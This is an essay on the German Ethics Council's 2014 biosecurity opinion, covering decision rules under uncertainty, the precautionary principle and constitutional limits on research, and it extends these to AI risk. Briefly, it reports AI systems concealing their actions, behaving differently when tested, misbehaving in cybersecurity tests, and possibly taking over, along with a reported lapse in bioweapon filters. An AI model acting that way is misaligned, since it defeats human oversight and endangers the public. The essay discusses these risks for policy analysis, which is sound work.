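| Complexity of the technique | Modest. Novices get further, but seldom to the end |
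| Expertise | Large for knowledge that people can write down, modest for tacit knowledge |
| Laboratory | Little direct effect. The novices in the trial received one ready-made |
| Money | Little direct effect. Better advice may save some failed attempts |

The technique may also become simpler. OpenAI has tested whether its models can improve a standard, harmless method for joining pieces of DNA. It chose this method partly because researchers can control all the components. Work with living cells does not allow that control, so a good result with the DNA method would not carry over easily to growing a virus.

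AI has therefore weakened the barrier the Council relied on most, scarce expertise, and has weakened the physical barriers much less. Rules on who may obtain dangerous agents, which the Council said make terrorists' work harder, now matter more because scarce expertise offers less protection.

A council using this list today would have to add a seventh criterion, the availability of a capable model without safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells its top model in two versions. The public version blocks dangerous biological requests, and only vetted organisations can apply for the version with looser restrictions. The danger to the public depends on this separation, which has not always worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported an eleven-month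 gap in the safeguards, from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in August. An estimate made during those months would have assumed a protection that was partly missing.

The Council's criteria list what a human attacker needs, so they are of little help in estimating the danger of losing control of an AI system. For that danger, Anthropic asks whether people rely heavily on the system, whether it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and whether it can pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing. These questions serve the same purpose as the Council's criteria, and in both cases there is no agreed way to turn the answers into a probability.

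### A date and a trigger

The Council did not say how long its 2014 estimate would remain valid, but it provided for some updating. Its proposed DURC Commission would publish an annual report on its own work. The Commission would also report regularly on new developments in the life sciences, though the Council did not say how often.

The federal government would also report to the Bundestag every four years, based on the commission's annual reports and a separate evaluation ordered by the government. It would mainly assess whether the procedure for DURC had worked, but it would also have to consider whether researchers should need formal approval for such projects. The German Ethics Council did not explicitly ask the government to estimate the danger again.

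Four years is a sensible interval for judging a procedure. With fewer than ten projects a year, the commission would have seen at most about forty by the first report, and an earlier assessment would have rested on only a few cases.

Four years between reports is far too long for estimating what AI can do. If a law like this had taken effect in 2015, the reports would have been due in 2019, 2023 and 2027, and every trial and model rating described above falls between the last two dates. Even ordinary scientific publishing lags behind new models. Hong's team finished its trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by September Anthropic was rating models several versions newer.

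Reporting more often would only partly solve this. Anthropic published at least four biological assessments of new models between June and November 2026, and most changed little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, found it only modestly different from the model of three weeks earlier. A parliament that received a report each time would soon stop reading them. The June assessment was the one that deserved attention. In it, Anthropic again placed a model below the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

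An estimate therefore also needs a trigger, an event that obliges somebody to revise it before the next regular date. Anthropic set a useful example in May 2025, when it switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 without waiting for proof that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. The company acted because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that possibility. Actual incidents can also be triggers. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

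A threshold is of little use if people decide only after seeing the results whether a model has crossed it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this complaint about the biological results Anthropic published in November. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed their task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would have put it above. He also doubts that this way of testing would catch the decisive model in advance.

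A council could answer that question in advance. It might commit to making a new estimate if novices with AI clearly outperform others across a whole laboratory workflow, if an expert panel rates a model as equal to a world-leading specialist, or if a developer discloses that its safeguards have failed. It would also need to name a body to watch for these events, because a part-time council with a small budget cannot follow every release. In biology, the Robert Koch Institute could do this. A fixed yearly review would catch slower changes that meet none of these conditions, and the report to parliament could still come every four years, as long as it dealt with the procedure.

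Dating an estimate takes almost no effort. OpenAI (2026) keeps a list of dated changes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and Hong's team put "Mid-2025" in the title of its paper, so readers can see at once how old the models are.

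## Deciding when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

A list of criteria helps an assessor think about misuse, but it doesn't produce a probability, and the usual way of deciding whether a risk is worth taking requires one. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers several rules for people who don't know how likely the outcomes are. The German Ethics Council considered four, found three unsuitable or of limited use for biosecurity, and chose the fourth, the precautionary principle, "for want of any more suitable starting points".

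### Damage multiplied by probability

The Council defined risk as the possible damage multiplied by the likelihood of the event. Suppose a laboratory accident would kill 10,000 people and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, which an authority can compare with the toll of activities it already permits. The Council based such comparisons on "pragmatic coherence", the principle that anyone who accepts a risk in one activity should also accept an equal or smaller risk of the same type in another if the benefit is the same. People sometimes accept risks inconsistently, so the Council distinguished the risks they accept from those that meet reasoned standards.

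This works for accidents because experience and simulations supply both numbers, but for a deliberate attack they supply only the size of the harm. A virus does the same damage whether a careless researcher or a terrorist releases it, but there have been too few biological attacks to show how often to expect one. The Council added that attackers either behave irrationally or plan with care, and that past cases are a poor guide to both. If the chance of an attack lay anywhere between one in 100 and one in a million a year, the expected toll would be somewhere between 100 deaths a year and one death a century, a range too wide for an authority to compare usefully with anything.

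The Council overstated the point a little. Even careful planners need a pathogen, skills and a laboratory, and the Council considered these when judging how likely misuse was. These requirements narrow the range of plausible probabilities, but not to a single number that anyone could multiply by the harm.

### Three rules and an invented experiment

An example shows how the rules work. An authority has to decide whether to allow an experiment that makes an animal virus more transmissible, which would help researchers prepare a vaccine. Afterwards, either nothing much happens, a similar virus emerges in nature, or somebody misuses the results. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

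| | Quiet future | Natural outbreak | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the experiment | 10 | −5 | −100 |
| Don't run it | 0 | −95 | −20 |

If there is neither an outbreak nor misuse, the experiment still yields some useful knowledge. If there is a natural outbreak, the experiment prevents most of the harm because a vaccine is nearly ready. If an attacker misuses the results, the outcome is a pandemic. Without those results, the attacker would have to use something cruder and would do less damage.

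The oldest rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who treated scenarios as equally likely when there was no reason to think otherwise. The average score is then about −32 for running the experiment and −38 for not running it, so the authority should run it. The Council objected that equal chances suit a die but not terrorism, whose probability is practically impossible to quantify. This objection is weak because the rule is designed for cases where the probabilities are unknown. A better objection is that the answer depends on how the authority divides up the scenarios, even if the experiment stays the same. If it lists "misuse by an insider" and "misuse by an outsider" separately, with the same scores, misuse counts twice. The averages become about −49 and −34, and the rule favours not running the experiment.

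Under the maximin rule, the authority picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −100 if it runs the experiment and −95 if it doesn't, so it must not run it. It thereby gives up a gain of 90 in an outbreak to avoid a worst outcome that is 5 lower. The Council criticised maximin for producing such results when two options could do similar harm but offer very different benefits. It also objected that information about probabilities is scarce in biosecurity, which is an odd objection because maximin doesn't use probabilities. But it thought the rule's caution justifiable where the consequences could otherwise be catastrophic.

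The third rule, minimax regret, is based on how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have. If the authority runs the experiment and misuse follows, it scores −100 when it could have scored −20, so its regret is 80.

| | Quiet future | Natural outbreak | Misuse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the experiment | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Don't run it | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

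Running the experiment has the smaller maximum regret, so this rule favours it. The Council replied that nobody can measure regret over lost lives the way one measures a financial loss. This objection is serious, but it applies to any method that weighs deaths against benefits on one scale, including Laplace's. Maximin avoids the objection because people only have to rank the outcomes.

Whether the rules disagree also depends on the score for misuse. At −90, all three favour running the experiment, and at −125, all three favour not running it. Someone who can change this guess by a quarter can therefore determine the result before the rules are applied.

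Now suppose that virologists agree on a 10% chance of a natural outbreak, and call the chance of misuse *p*. The remaining probability, 0.9 − *p*, belongs to the quiet future. Compared with not running the experiment, running it gains 10 in the quiet future and 90 in an outbreak, and loses 80 under misuse. The average advantage is

10 × (0.9 − *p*) + 90 × 0.1 − 80 × *p* = 18 − 90*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 0.2. Running the experiment is better in expectation if misuse is less than 20% likely, and the chance of misuse is the number that the Council says nobody has.

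The authority only has to know whether the chance of misuse is above or below 20%, not the exact figure. The Council's view that most terrorists would prefer natural agents or traditional weapons suggests that it is well below. But −100 may be far too mild a score for a pandemic. At −1,000, the threshold falls to about 1.8%, and at −10,000 to about 0.2%. Nobody can say with any confidence whether the chance of misuse is above or below 0.2%, so not knowing the probability matters most for the worst catastrophes.

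### The weak and strong precautionary principle

According to the precautionary principle, a threat of serious and irreversible damage can justify restrictions even when no reliable risk analysis exists. *Zu diesem Heft* (Vöneky 2015) introduces a journal issue on the German debate in which the philosopher Thomas Reydon traces the principle to the environmental politics of the 1970s and 1980s. Philosophers took it up only later, and it still has no agreed wording.

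Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific proof of harm is no reason to forgo protective measures. The best-known wording is in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. The strong version reverses the burden of proof, forbidding a risky activity until someone shows that it is safe enough. The Council feared that the strong version could shut down large areas of research without any evidence that they do harm.

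The Council named the philosopher Hans Jonas as a source of the more cautious tradition. In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), Jonas argued that modern technology affects people far away and generations not yet born, who have no say in decisions about it. Older ethics dealt with how people should treat each other and took humanity's continued existence for granted. Jonas therefore added a duty to act so that genuine human life on Earth can continue, and advised giving the most weight to the most pessimistic forecast when the probabilities are uncertain. The Council summarised his view as a duty to avoid the greatest imaginable damage without weighing it against any benefits. This is close to maximin, applied to the survival of humanity. The Council shared Jonas's concern about irreversible harm, but it wanted scientists and the state to weigh freedom of research against safety, which his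 rule does not allow.

It turned the weak version into four duties:

- **Burden of argument.** In case of doubt, freedom comes first. The state needs good grounds for believing that a technology could do harm before it restricts it, but it doesn't need scientific proof.
- **Research.** The state and society must support work that reduces the uncertainty, starting early in a new field and including its ethics.
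- **Risk provision.** The state and scientists must take measures to reduce the danger and must monitor research. In certain cases this can justify a prohibition.
- **Public dialogue.** Members of the public should take part in the discussion. Where no established method of risk assessment works, experts cannot dismiss lay people's concerns by pointing to their lack of knowledge.

The duty to hold a dialogue matters to the decision itself. If the answer depends on whether a pandemic scores −100 or −1,000, it depends partly on a value judgement, on which virologists have no special authority.

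### Three tests of which option is safer

The Council also rejected the idea that safety is the absence of accidents, because a very dangerous activity can go well for a long time. It found "safer" a more useful word than "safe" and proposed three tests for comparing options. People should first prefer the option whose consequences they can best predict. Among predictable options, they should prefer the one whose harmful consequences they can best contain. If several options meet both tests, they should prefer the one they can most easily reverse.

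The tests separate the decision to run an experiment from the decision to publish it, which were conflated in the dispute over the ferret experiments. Publication is less reversible than the experiment, because a laboratory can destroy a virus that it has kept under control but can't take back a published method. An authority could therefore reasonably permit the experiment and restrict its publication.

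The tests are less convincing as a general rule for catastrophic risks. The Council assumed that the consequences were limited in scope, which excludes a pandemic. Putting predictability first is also questionable, because a disaster that is certain to happen is also predictable. Nor do the tests clearly favour abstaining from the experiment. The authority can easily reverse that decision by permitting the experiment next year, but this helps little if the natural outbreak comes first.

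### Whether the weak version decides anything

Applied to the table of scores, the weak version only rules out the argument that the authority must leave the experiment alone because nobody has proved that misuse will happen. The authority still has to decide how much to restrict the experiment, and the Council admitted that there were no generally accepted criteria for this. Except in extreme cases, nobody had established how bad a conceivable harm must be to justify binding restrictions when its likelihood is unknown.

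Reydon went further and argued that the principle has no function in biosecurity. In biosafety, he wrote, it justifies provisional measures while scientists study the hazard, and once they understand it, ordinary risk assessment takes over. But scientists can't learn what terrorists intend to do with a virus by studying it, so in biosecurity the uncertainty never ends. He added that the state already has a duty to protect its citizens' lives, and that this duty and a credible threat are enough to justify measures without the weak version of the principle. He thought the same was true of a moderate version, which requires protective measures rather than just permitting them, and he read the Council as leaning towards that one.

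The opinion provides grounds for a reply. The state's duty to protect applies only above a certain level of danger, and the Council explained that finding that level requires authorities to consider both how likely and how bad the damage would be. So the duty needs a probability too. Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, officials who lack a probability should not treat missing proof as a sign of safety. Reydon was also too pessimistic about research. It may never reveal intentions, but the laboratory trial with novices shows that researchers can measure how far untrained people get. He was right that the principle doesn't select any particular measure. He suggested collecting precedents for specific cases instead, because biosecurity cases may have too little in common for general rules. He did not develop this suggestion, and it would be least useful for a danger without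 precedent.

The Council also recorded a more basic disagreement. Some held that only significant and sufficiently real dangers can justify restrictions on science, and that misuse is too abstract to count. Others thought bioterrorism was real enough already. The weak version cannot settle this disagreement, because it applies only once people agree there are good grounds for concern.

The Council's approach is useful because it encourages an authority to look for other options. The Council wrote that there is no third possibility between acting and not acting, which is true of any one course of action, but most of the measures it discussed create new courses of action. Suppose the authority lets the experiment go ahead in a high-security laboratory with vetted staff, and the researchers share the methods only with vaccine developers. To illustrate, we might score this option 6 in a quiet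 future, −25 in an outbreak and −40 under misuse. It is then the best option under Laplace, maximin and minimax regret. With a 10% chance of an outbreak, it also has the highest expected score for any chance of misuse between about 9% and 48%. These invented scores are generous, and real restrictions may protect less or have greater drawbacks. But a good compromise makes the unknown probability matter less, and none of the three rules would have led anyone to look for one.

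### Whether the strong version also forbids abstaining

In the original table, the strong version forbids the experiment because nobody can show that running it is safe. Nobody can show that abstaining is safe either, since abstaining scores −95 in a natural outbreak. If the rule covers every choice, it forbids both options and gives no guidance. Its defenders can avoid this by applying it only to activities, but then they have to explain why deaths from a preventable outbreak should count for less than deaths from a misused experiment.

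The Council reported a practical version of this objection, that a country which abstains from research may be slower to recognise an attack and have fewer treatments. The other side replied that this matters only where the research is certain to help, and that nobody can be certain of this in basic research. People who argue this way require the benefits to be certain but the harm only to be possible. Their reply is still somewhat persuasive for the ferret experiments, because opponents of those experiments doubted that anyone could forecast a pandemic from a list of mutations. If the benefit of the invented experiment were equally doubtful, the −5 in the table should be closer to −95, and the case for running the experiment would be weaker under every rule that counts benefits.

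Reydon also faulted the strong version because nobody can satisfy it. Researchers would have to carry out at least part of an experiment to prove that its results are harmless, and they could not prove that nobody will misuse those results without knowing what every potential attacker will do.

Readers disagreed about which version of the precautionary principle the Council had adopted. In *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology*, Edwards (2014) took the principle to mean that scientists must demonstrate that dual-use research of concern (DURC) should go ahead. This reading is close to the strong version, which the Council had not adopted as its general rule. Edwards was quoting the English summary because the full opinion had not yet come out in English. A council that invokes the precautionary principle without saying in its summary which version it means should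 expect the same confusion. Edwards also thought that many of the wider concerns about synthetic biology, such as de-skilling, were better called "anxieties" than risks because discussion of them was largely speculative.

### Experts who do state a probability

The difficulty with AI is different, because experts state many probabilities but disagree about them. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before that event, held at Harvard University, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the question and gave a mean of 50.5%. People who attend such an event have probably already thought about the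 danger, and AI had advanced considerably since the survey.

Individual estimates of the chance of "doom" range from effectively zero to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 20% for Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These figures are hard to compare because many are undated, "doom" can mean either extinction or a permanent loss of power, and people make different assumptions about how developers and governments will respond.

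These details matter a great deal in recent statements by Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in this sense need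 not mean extinction.

In a podcast published a week after the first lecture, Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the danger of an AI takeover at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the three-year risk near 50% if the AI labs take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). The two estimates are compatible because they cover different periods and assume different behaviour, but they would seem to conflict if quoted without those conditions.

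### Whether disputed numbers are better than none

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Her example is the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. She is right that these are not measured frequencies, since no AI catastrophe has happened. They express how strongly someone believes that one will. They are also easily altered when repeated, and her own article changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

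Agreement would not make them reliable either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the question put to researchers in the 2023 survey. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. But the models have probably learned from much of the same text, in which people often mention 10%, so their answers are not 241 independent estimates.

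Still, people who avoid numbers usually describe the risk in words, which makes disagreement hard to see. One listener may take "meaningful risk" to mean 1% and another 30%, and neither will notice. An estimate like "10% over the next year" is specific enough to dispute. An authority that refuses to give a number also still implies one by its decision. If it accepts the scores in the first table, tries to do best on average and runs the experiment, it is acting as if misuse were less than 20% likely, even if it says that nobody can know.

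The estimates are most useful when a council first works out its threshold, the probability at which its decision would change. If the threshold is 20%, the researchers' median of 5% and Christiano's three-year figure of nearly 50% lead to opposite decisions, and the council has to find out why they differ. If the threshold is about 2%, as in the example with a score of −1,000, both lead to the same decision, and only people who put the danger close to zero still disagree. If the threshold is 10%, the decision depends on how the council summarises the survey. The median is below the threshold, but a minority of researchers gave very high answers, which pulls the mean above it. A council that trusted the minority as much as everyone else would use the mean, while one that suspected exaggeration might prefer the median. The council should say which it will use before it looks at the results.

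A larger problem is that most surveys cover AI as a whole, while a council has to judge a particular measure. If one company paused and its rivals carried on, the overall danger might hardly change, even if it was very high. The council needs two estimates for the same event and date, one with the measure and one without. Christiano's statements come closer to this than the 2023 survey question does, because he distinguishes between outcomes with and without precautions.

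Experts may also agree on what to do while disagreeing about the probability of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This does not show that they are right, but a council can learn more from such an answer than from another average of probabilities.

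### Precaution against loss of control

Two of Reydon's objections are much weaker when applied to loss of control over AI. He argued that Jonas's principle was meant for dangers larger than most biosecurity cases, because even a brutal attack would not end human life. But an AI takeover that left humanity extinct or permanently without power is the kind of case Jonas wrote about. Reydon also argued that studying a virus cannot reveal a terrorist's intentions. With loss of control, the uncertainty is largely about the AI system itself, which researchers can study, so the duty to do research is more useful than it was in biosecurity. However, a system that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

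Jonas's refusal to weigh benefits remains a problem. If advanced AI could also help prevent another threat to human survival, both developing it and abandoning it could end in catastrophe, and giving the most weight to the worst forecast would no longer be enough to decide between them.

The test of reversibility is easier to apply. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that other people have copied. Christiano argues for a pause on the same basis. Constantin reported that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thought would take at least months. If developers later had to slow down for safety, an adversary with the stolen methods could race ahead. A government could accept this argument under the weak version without deciding whether the chance of a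 takeover is 5% or 50%. It would also have to consider the disadvantages of a pause. Christiano admitted that few people share his view.

The strong version also has supporters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would bind all the relevant companies and governments. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Under the strong version, a developer would have to show that it could control such a system before building it, and at present none could. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of success. This problem differs from the one Reydon found in biology, where nobody will ever be able to prove what all potential attackers intend. Researchers might one day be able to show that a particular AI system is under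 control, so a ban on those terms could end.

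## Whether the most dangerous research may be forbidden

The Council adopted the weak version of the precautionary principle, which allows the state to prohibit research in certain cases but doesn't specify which. Its members could not agree on those cases, but they did agree on most of the constitutional law, which determines who has to justify what.

### What the constitution protects

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees freedom of research, and no clause lets parliament limit this freedom for reasons of its own choosing. Parliament can restrict research only to protect something else that the constitution protects, so public unease about an experiment would not be enough. The restriction must also be proportionate, which means that it has to help, that no milder measure would work equally well, and that the burden on researchers is reasonable given what it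 achieves. The German Ethics Council named life and health, the environment, animals and peace as goods that could justify a restriction.

The Federal Constitutional Court counts as science any "serious, planned attempt to establish truth". Some legal scholars would protect only the responsible use of scientific freedom, so a reckless experiment would fall outside the constitutional guarantee. The Council rejected this view because the guarantee exists to keep science open-ended and independent. A dangerous experiment is therefore still protected research, and the burden of proof is on the state when it weighs the danger against scientific freedom.

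The state also has a constitutional duty to protect people's lives. Parliament has wide discretion in how to do this, from appealing to professional standards to imposing a ban, but it must provide a minimum of effective protection. It must also settle the essential questions itself rather than leave them to officials. Weighing an experiment against its risks is hardest when it is meant to improve public health, because lives are then at stake whether it is allowed or forbidden.

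Freedom of research is a strong right but not an absolute one. Vöneky, who led the Council's working group, contrasted it with human dignity, which the state may not violate for any purpose under German law. Torture, for example, is unlawful even to prevent a major terrorist attack. Freedom of research already has limits, since researchers need permission to test drugs on people, work with embryonic stem cells or do research in Antarctica.

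She also cited a 2010 case to support the state's duty to assess even unlikely risks. Someone had complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. The court declined to take up the complaint, holding that a complainant must explain how the experiment could cause the disaster, even one of that size. This is easy to explain for an altered influenza virus, because the way influenza spreads is well understood.

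At the time, German law did not forbid any experiment because of the risk of misuse. Constantin Teetzmann, a legal scholar at Freiburg, showed this in Vöneky's journal issue with an imaginary researcher. She could lawfully carry out a project with potential for misuse even if a safer and equally good alternative existed. But she might need an export licence to publish the method in a journal outside the EU, unless the work was basic research or the information was already public. In 2012 the Dutch authorities required such a licence before one of the ferret papers could appear in *Science*.

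Teetzmann considered the EU licence requirement for publications unlawful. Officials could take into account anything they thought relevant, so a court had no standard for checking their decisions. A law that banned experiments would face the same problem if its criteria were equally vague.

### Concrete and abstract danger

The Council's members all accepted that only constitutionally protected goods can justify a restriction. They disagreed about whether bioterrorism threatens those goods seriously enough.

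In German police law, a danger is concrete when harm is sufficiently likely in a particular situation, for example when a man with a grudge has obtained anthrax spores. It is abstract when a type of situation tends to lead to harm. The Council used "abstract" more loosely, for events with a low probability and an uncertain scale. One side put the misuse of DURC in this category and concluded that such a danger justifies far-reaching restrictions on science to a very limited extent at most. The other side replied that the threat to very many lives is real and therefore concrete enough.

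This reply is insufficient, because the anthrax letters of 2001 prove that attacks happen but not that anyone would use the results of a particular influenza project. The sceptics, however, require too much evidence. If the state could act only once it knew of a planned attack, it would usually be too late to do anything about the research, because the method would already be published.

The Council's own chapter on constitutional law suggests a solution. The state's duty to protect can begin before there is a danger in the sense of police law. The state clearly has to act if there are grounds to expect a specific attack with biological weapons, but simple rules on procedure and organisation can be enough if there is only a general risk of misuse. So the less specific the danger, the milder the measure should be. A duty to consult a commission easily meets this standard, but a ban needs a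 better justification, and the Council was divided on whether a ban was justified.

### Refusing to pay

A public funder can stop many experiments without banning them. The German Ethics Council held that withholding money for a project does not, in principle, restrict freedom of research, because the constitution protects researchers from interference but does not entitle them to a grant for a particular project. The funder therefore doesn't have to weigh its decision against that freedom and only has to treat applicants equally. A scientist whose application fails may still do the work with other funding.

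Some constitutional lawyers thought this too simple. Universities' basic budgets have shrunk and researchers depend on outside grants, so conditions on those grants may leave them little real choice. The lawyers argued that, beyond a certain point, steering research with money needs the same justification as steering it by law. Parts of the opinion support them, since it describes life-science projects as generally dependent on funding and explains that the state has a duty to create conditions in which science can work freely.

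The strength of the objection depends on how many funders a field has. If a single public body pays for nearly all the work on dangerous viruses, its refusal to fund a project is very close to a ban. The Council's view is more plausible where researchers have several possible funders. Neither view helps with a company that pays for its own experiments, since refusing a grant can't stop them.

### The presumption of inadmissibility

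The members agreed that DURC needed special attention when it makes a microbe so much more harmful that its escape or release could cause a serious epidemic among people, but they disagreed about what the rule for such work should be.

Some members wanted a presumption of inadmissibility, under which such work is forbidden unless it is likely to reduce dangers to human life or health, with a benefit that is "direct, concrete and preponderant". "Preponderant" means that the benefit outweighs the possible harm. "Direct" and "concrete" exclude the usual justification for basic research, that more knowledge about a virus will probably be useful some day. The researchers would not have to prove that the benefit will come, but it would have to be likely before they start.

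These members argued that a general law would serve democracy, the rule of law and the state's duty to protect life better than a series of individual decisions. This argument has some force, because Parliament would debate the question in public before any particular laboratory had money and careers at stake, and all researchers would know the rule in advance. Vöneky supported the presumption and added that these experiments, unlike other research in the biological sciences, create new and high risks for public health. Since the researcher's own action makes the microbe more harmful, the researcher should have to show why the experiment is worth doing.

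She also argued, against the common view, that it is rational to aim for zero risk when a virus could cause a pandemic, because the harm would be so great. Societies accept deaths on the roads, by contrast, because people benefit directly from driving and drivers consent to the danger. Taken literally, her argument would require a complete ban, since nothing else reduces the risk from an experiment to zero, but the presumption she supported has an exception. Her point about who creates the danger supports that presumption better.

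The other members wanted a commission to weigh every DURC project on its merits. It would object only if the risks were indefensible compared with what the research might achieve, particularly if they posed a disproportionate threat to public health or the environment. These members stressed the freedom of science and its potential benefit to society. They also saw little use in a special category within DURC, because there were very few projects and all of them involved agents usable in principle as weapons of mass destruction.

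The small number of projects does make individual review practical, but it also weakens the complaint that a presumption would obstruct science, because a rule affecting perhaps one or two experiments a year leaves nearly all of biology alone.

In many cases, the two approaches would lead to the same vote:

| What the commission finds | Case-by-case weighing | Presumption of inadmissibility |
|---|---|---|
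| The risk clearly outweighs the benefit | Against | Against |
| A direct health benefit is probable and outweighs the risk | In favour | In favour |
| The benefit is worth the risk but only indirect | In favour | Against |
| Nobody can tell which is greater | Probably in favour | Against |

The entry "probably in favour" reflects an ambiguity in the proposal. The commission was supposed to ask whether a project's benefits justified its risks, which suggests that the researchers had to make a case for it. But the commission had to vote against a project only if it found the risk unjustifiable.

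The last row matters most. The Council argued that nobody can estimate the probability of misuse, and it accepted that the benefits of basic research are also hard to predict. A commission that took both points seriously would often be unable to tell whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Many of the difficult decisions would then depend on the rule for doubtful cases, which is the rule the members disagreed on.

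### Whether the rule covers the ferret experiments

The presumption may not apply to the ferret experiments that started the debate. It covers work that increases a microbe's "virulence", meaning the harm it does to those it infects. The experiments made H5N1 more transmissible, which the Council lists separately from virulence. H5N1 was already deadly in people, so once it could spread it would be dangerous even without greater virulence. Read strictly, the rule would not forbid making a deadly virus contagious, although it would forbid making a contagious virus deadlier. Its supporters can hardly have intended this, and the reference to a serious epidemic suggests a broader meaning, but a researcher's lawyer would certainly raise the strict reading.

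If the presumption applied, the experiments would probably have failed its test. Opponents doubted that the results would help health authorities prepare for a pandemic. Even if the results did help, the benefit would depend on many later steps by other people, so it would be hard to call it direct.

In another respect the wording is better than the Council's list of experiment types, which covers only work "intended" to have a certain effect. The presumption also applies if the researchers should have anticipated the effect.

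### How the opinion records the split

The disagreement appears three times in the German Ethics Council's opinion. A chapter on principles describes both positions without naming anyone. The recommendations for the code of conduct and those for the DURC Commission each give the rule that all members supported, then add a paragraph beginning "Some members of the Ethics Council are, in addition, of the opinion".

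The proposal also becomes weaker along the way. In the chapter on principles, its supporters want a general law that prohibits the research. In the recommendations, the presumption has become a standard in a code of conduct and an instruction to a commission that only gives advice. A negative vote would stop the project's funding, but a company using its own money could lawfully ignore it. (Various members also wanted a federal authority to approve DURC projects, which would have closed this gap.)

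"Some" could mean three of the 26 members or twelve, and the paragraph does not name them. The American board, by contrast, announced that it had voted 12 to 6 on Fouchier's paper. The head of the working group revealed a year later, in a footnote to her own article, that she was one of the supporters. By May 2014 she had spent almost two years on the subject, so a minister who knew then of her support might have taken the proposal more seriously.

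The recommendations state the minority's rule but omit its arguments, which is a greater loss than the missing names. Those arguments take up about ninety words in a chapter that many politicians will not have read. Neither side applied its rule to an actual experiment, not even the ferret research, so readers cannot tell how far apart they were. The disagreement might have been small, or the two sides might have agreed on precaution but reached opposite decisions in the case everyone was worried about.

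A council has good reasons to be discreet about a split. Members can change their minds more easily if nobody has counted their positions, and politicians sometimes use a published split as an excuse to do nothing. But a council can publish a count and a worked example without attaching names to either. If it publishes neither, a government can adopt the agreed measures and treat the question of prohibition as closed, even though the Council left it open.

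### The lawyers who thought it went too far

The critics among the constitutional lawyers objected most strongly to the presumption. They thought it could hardly survive as a statute, because it reverses the burden of proof for a freedom that the constitution grants without conditions. They also objected that it takes no account of how safely a laboratory works, and that scientists can seldom show the required benefit in advance, since they would not need the experiment if they already knew the result. They preferred strict containment rules, which limit how people do the research but not what they may find out. They noted that Germany already permits some releases of genetically modified organisms, although some uncertainty always remains.

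They also criticized measures that the whole Council supported. The Council wanted researchers and the commission to ask whether a project's benefits justify its risks. The critics replied that the constitution also protects research with no apparent use. They relied on the Federal Constitutional Court's view that science serves society best when it does not have to prove its usefulness. On this view, the state may weigh the freedom of research against people's lives, but it may not first ask what the research is good for. The critics also objected to restricting scientists because of what unknown third parties might do with their results, at least without factual evidence of a threat.

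The German Ethics Council's 2014 opinion identifies an imbalance that also affects debates about AI. Someone who warns of a pandemic can describe a vivid disaster without saying how likely it is. A researcher who answers that the work may eventually improve medicine sounds vague by comparison, although both claims are uncertain.

Vöneky disagreed that legal rules would restrict research disproportionately. The binding rules would apply only to DURC, perhaps ten projects a year, and a code of conduct would cover everything else. She argued that parliament has to decide how to balance freedom of research against the duty to protect life when the two conflict, and that passing a law acknowledges the importance of both.

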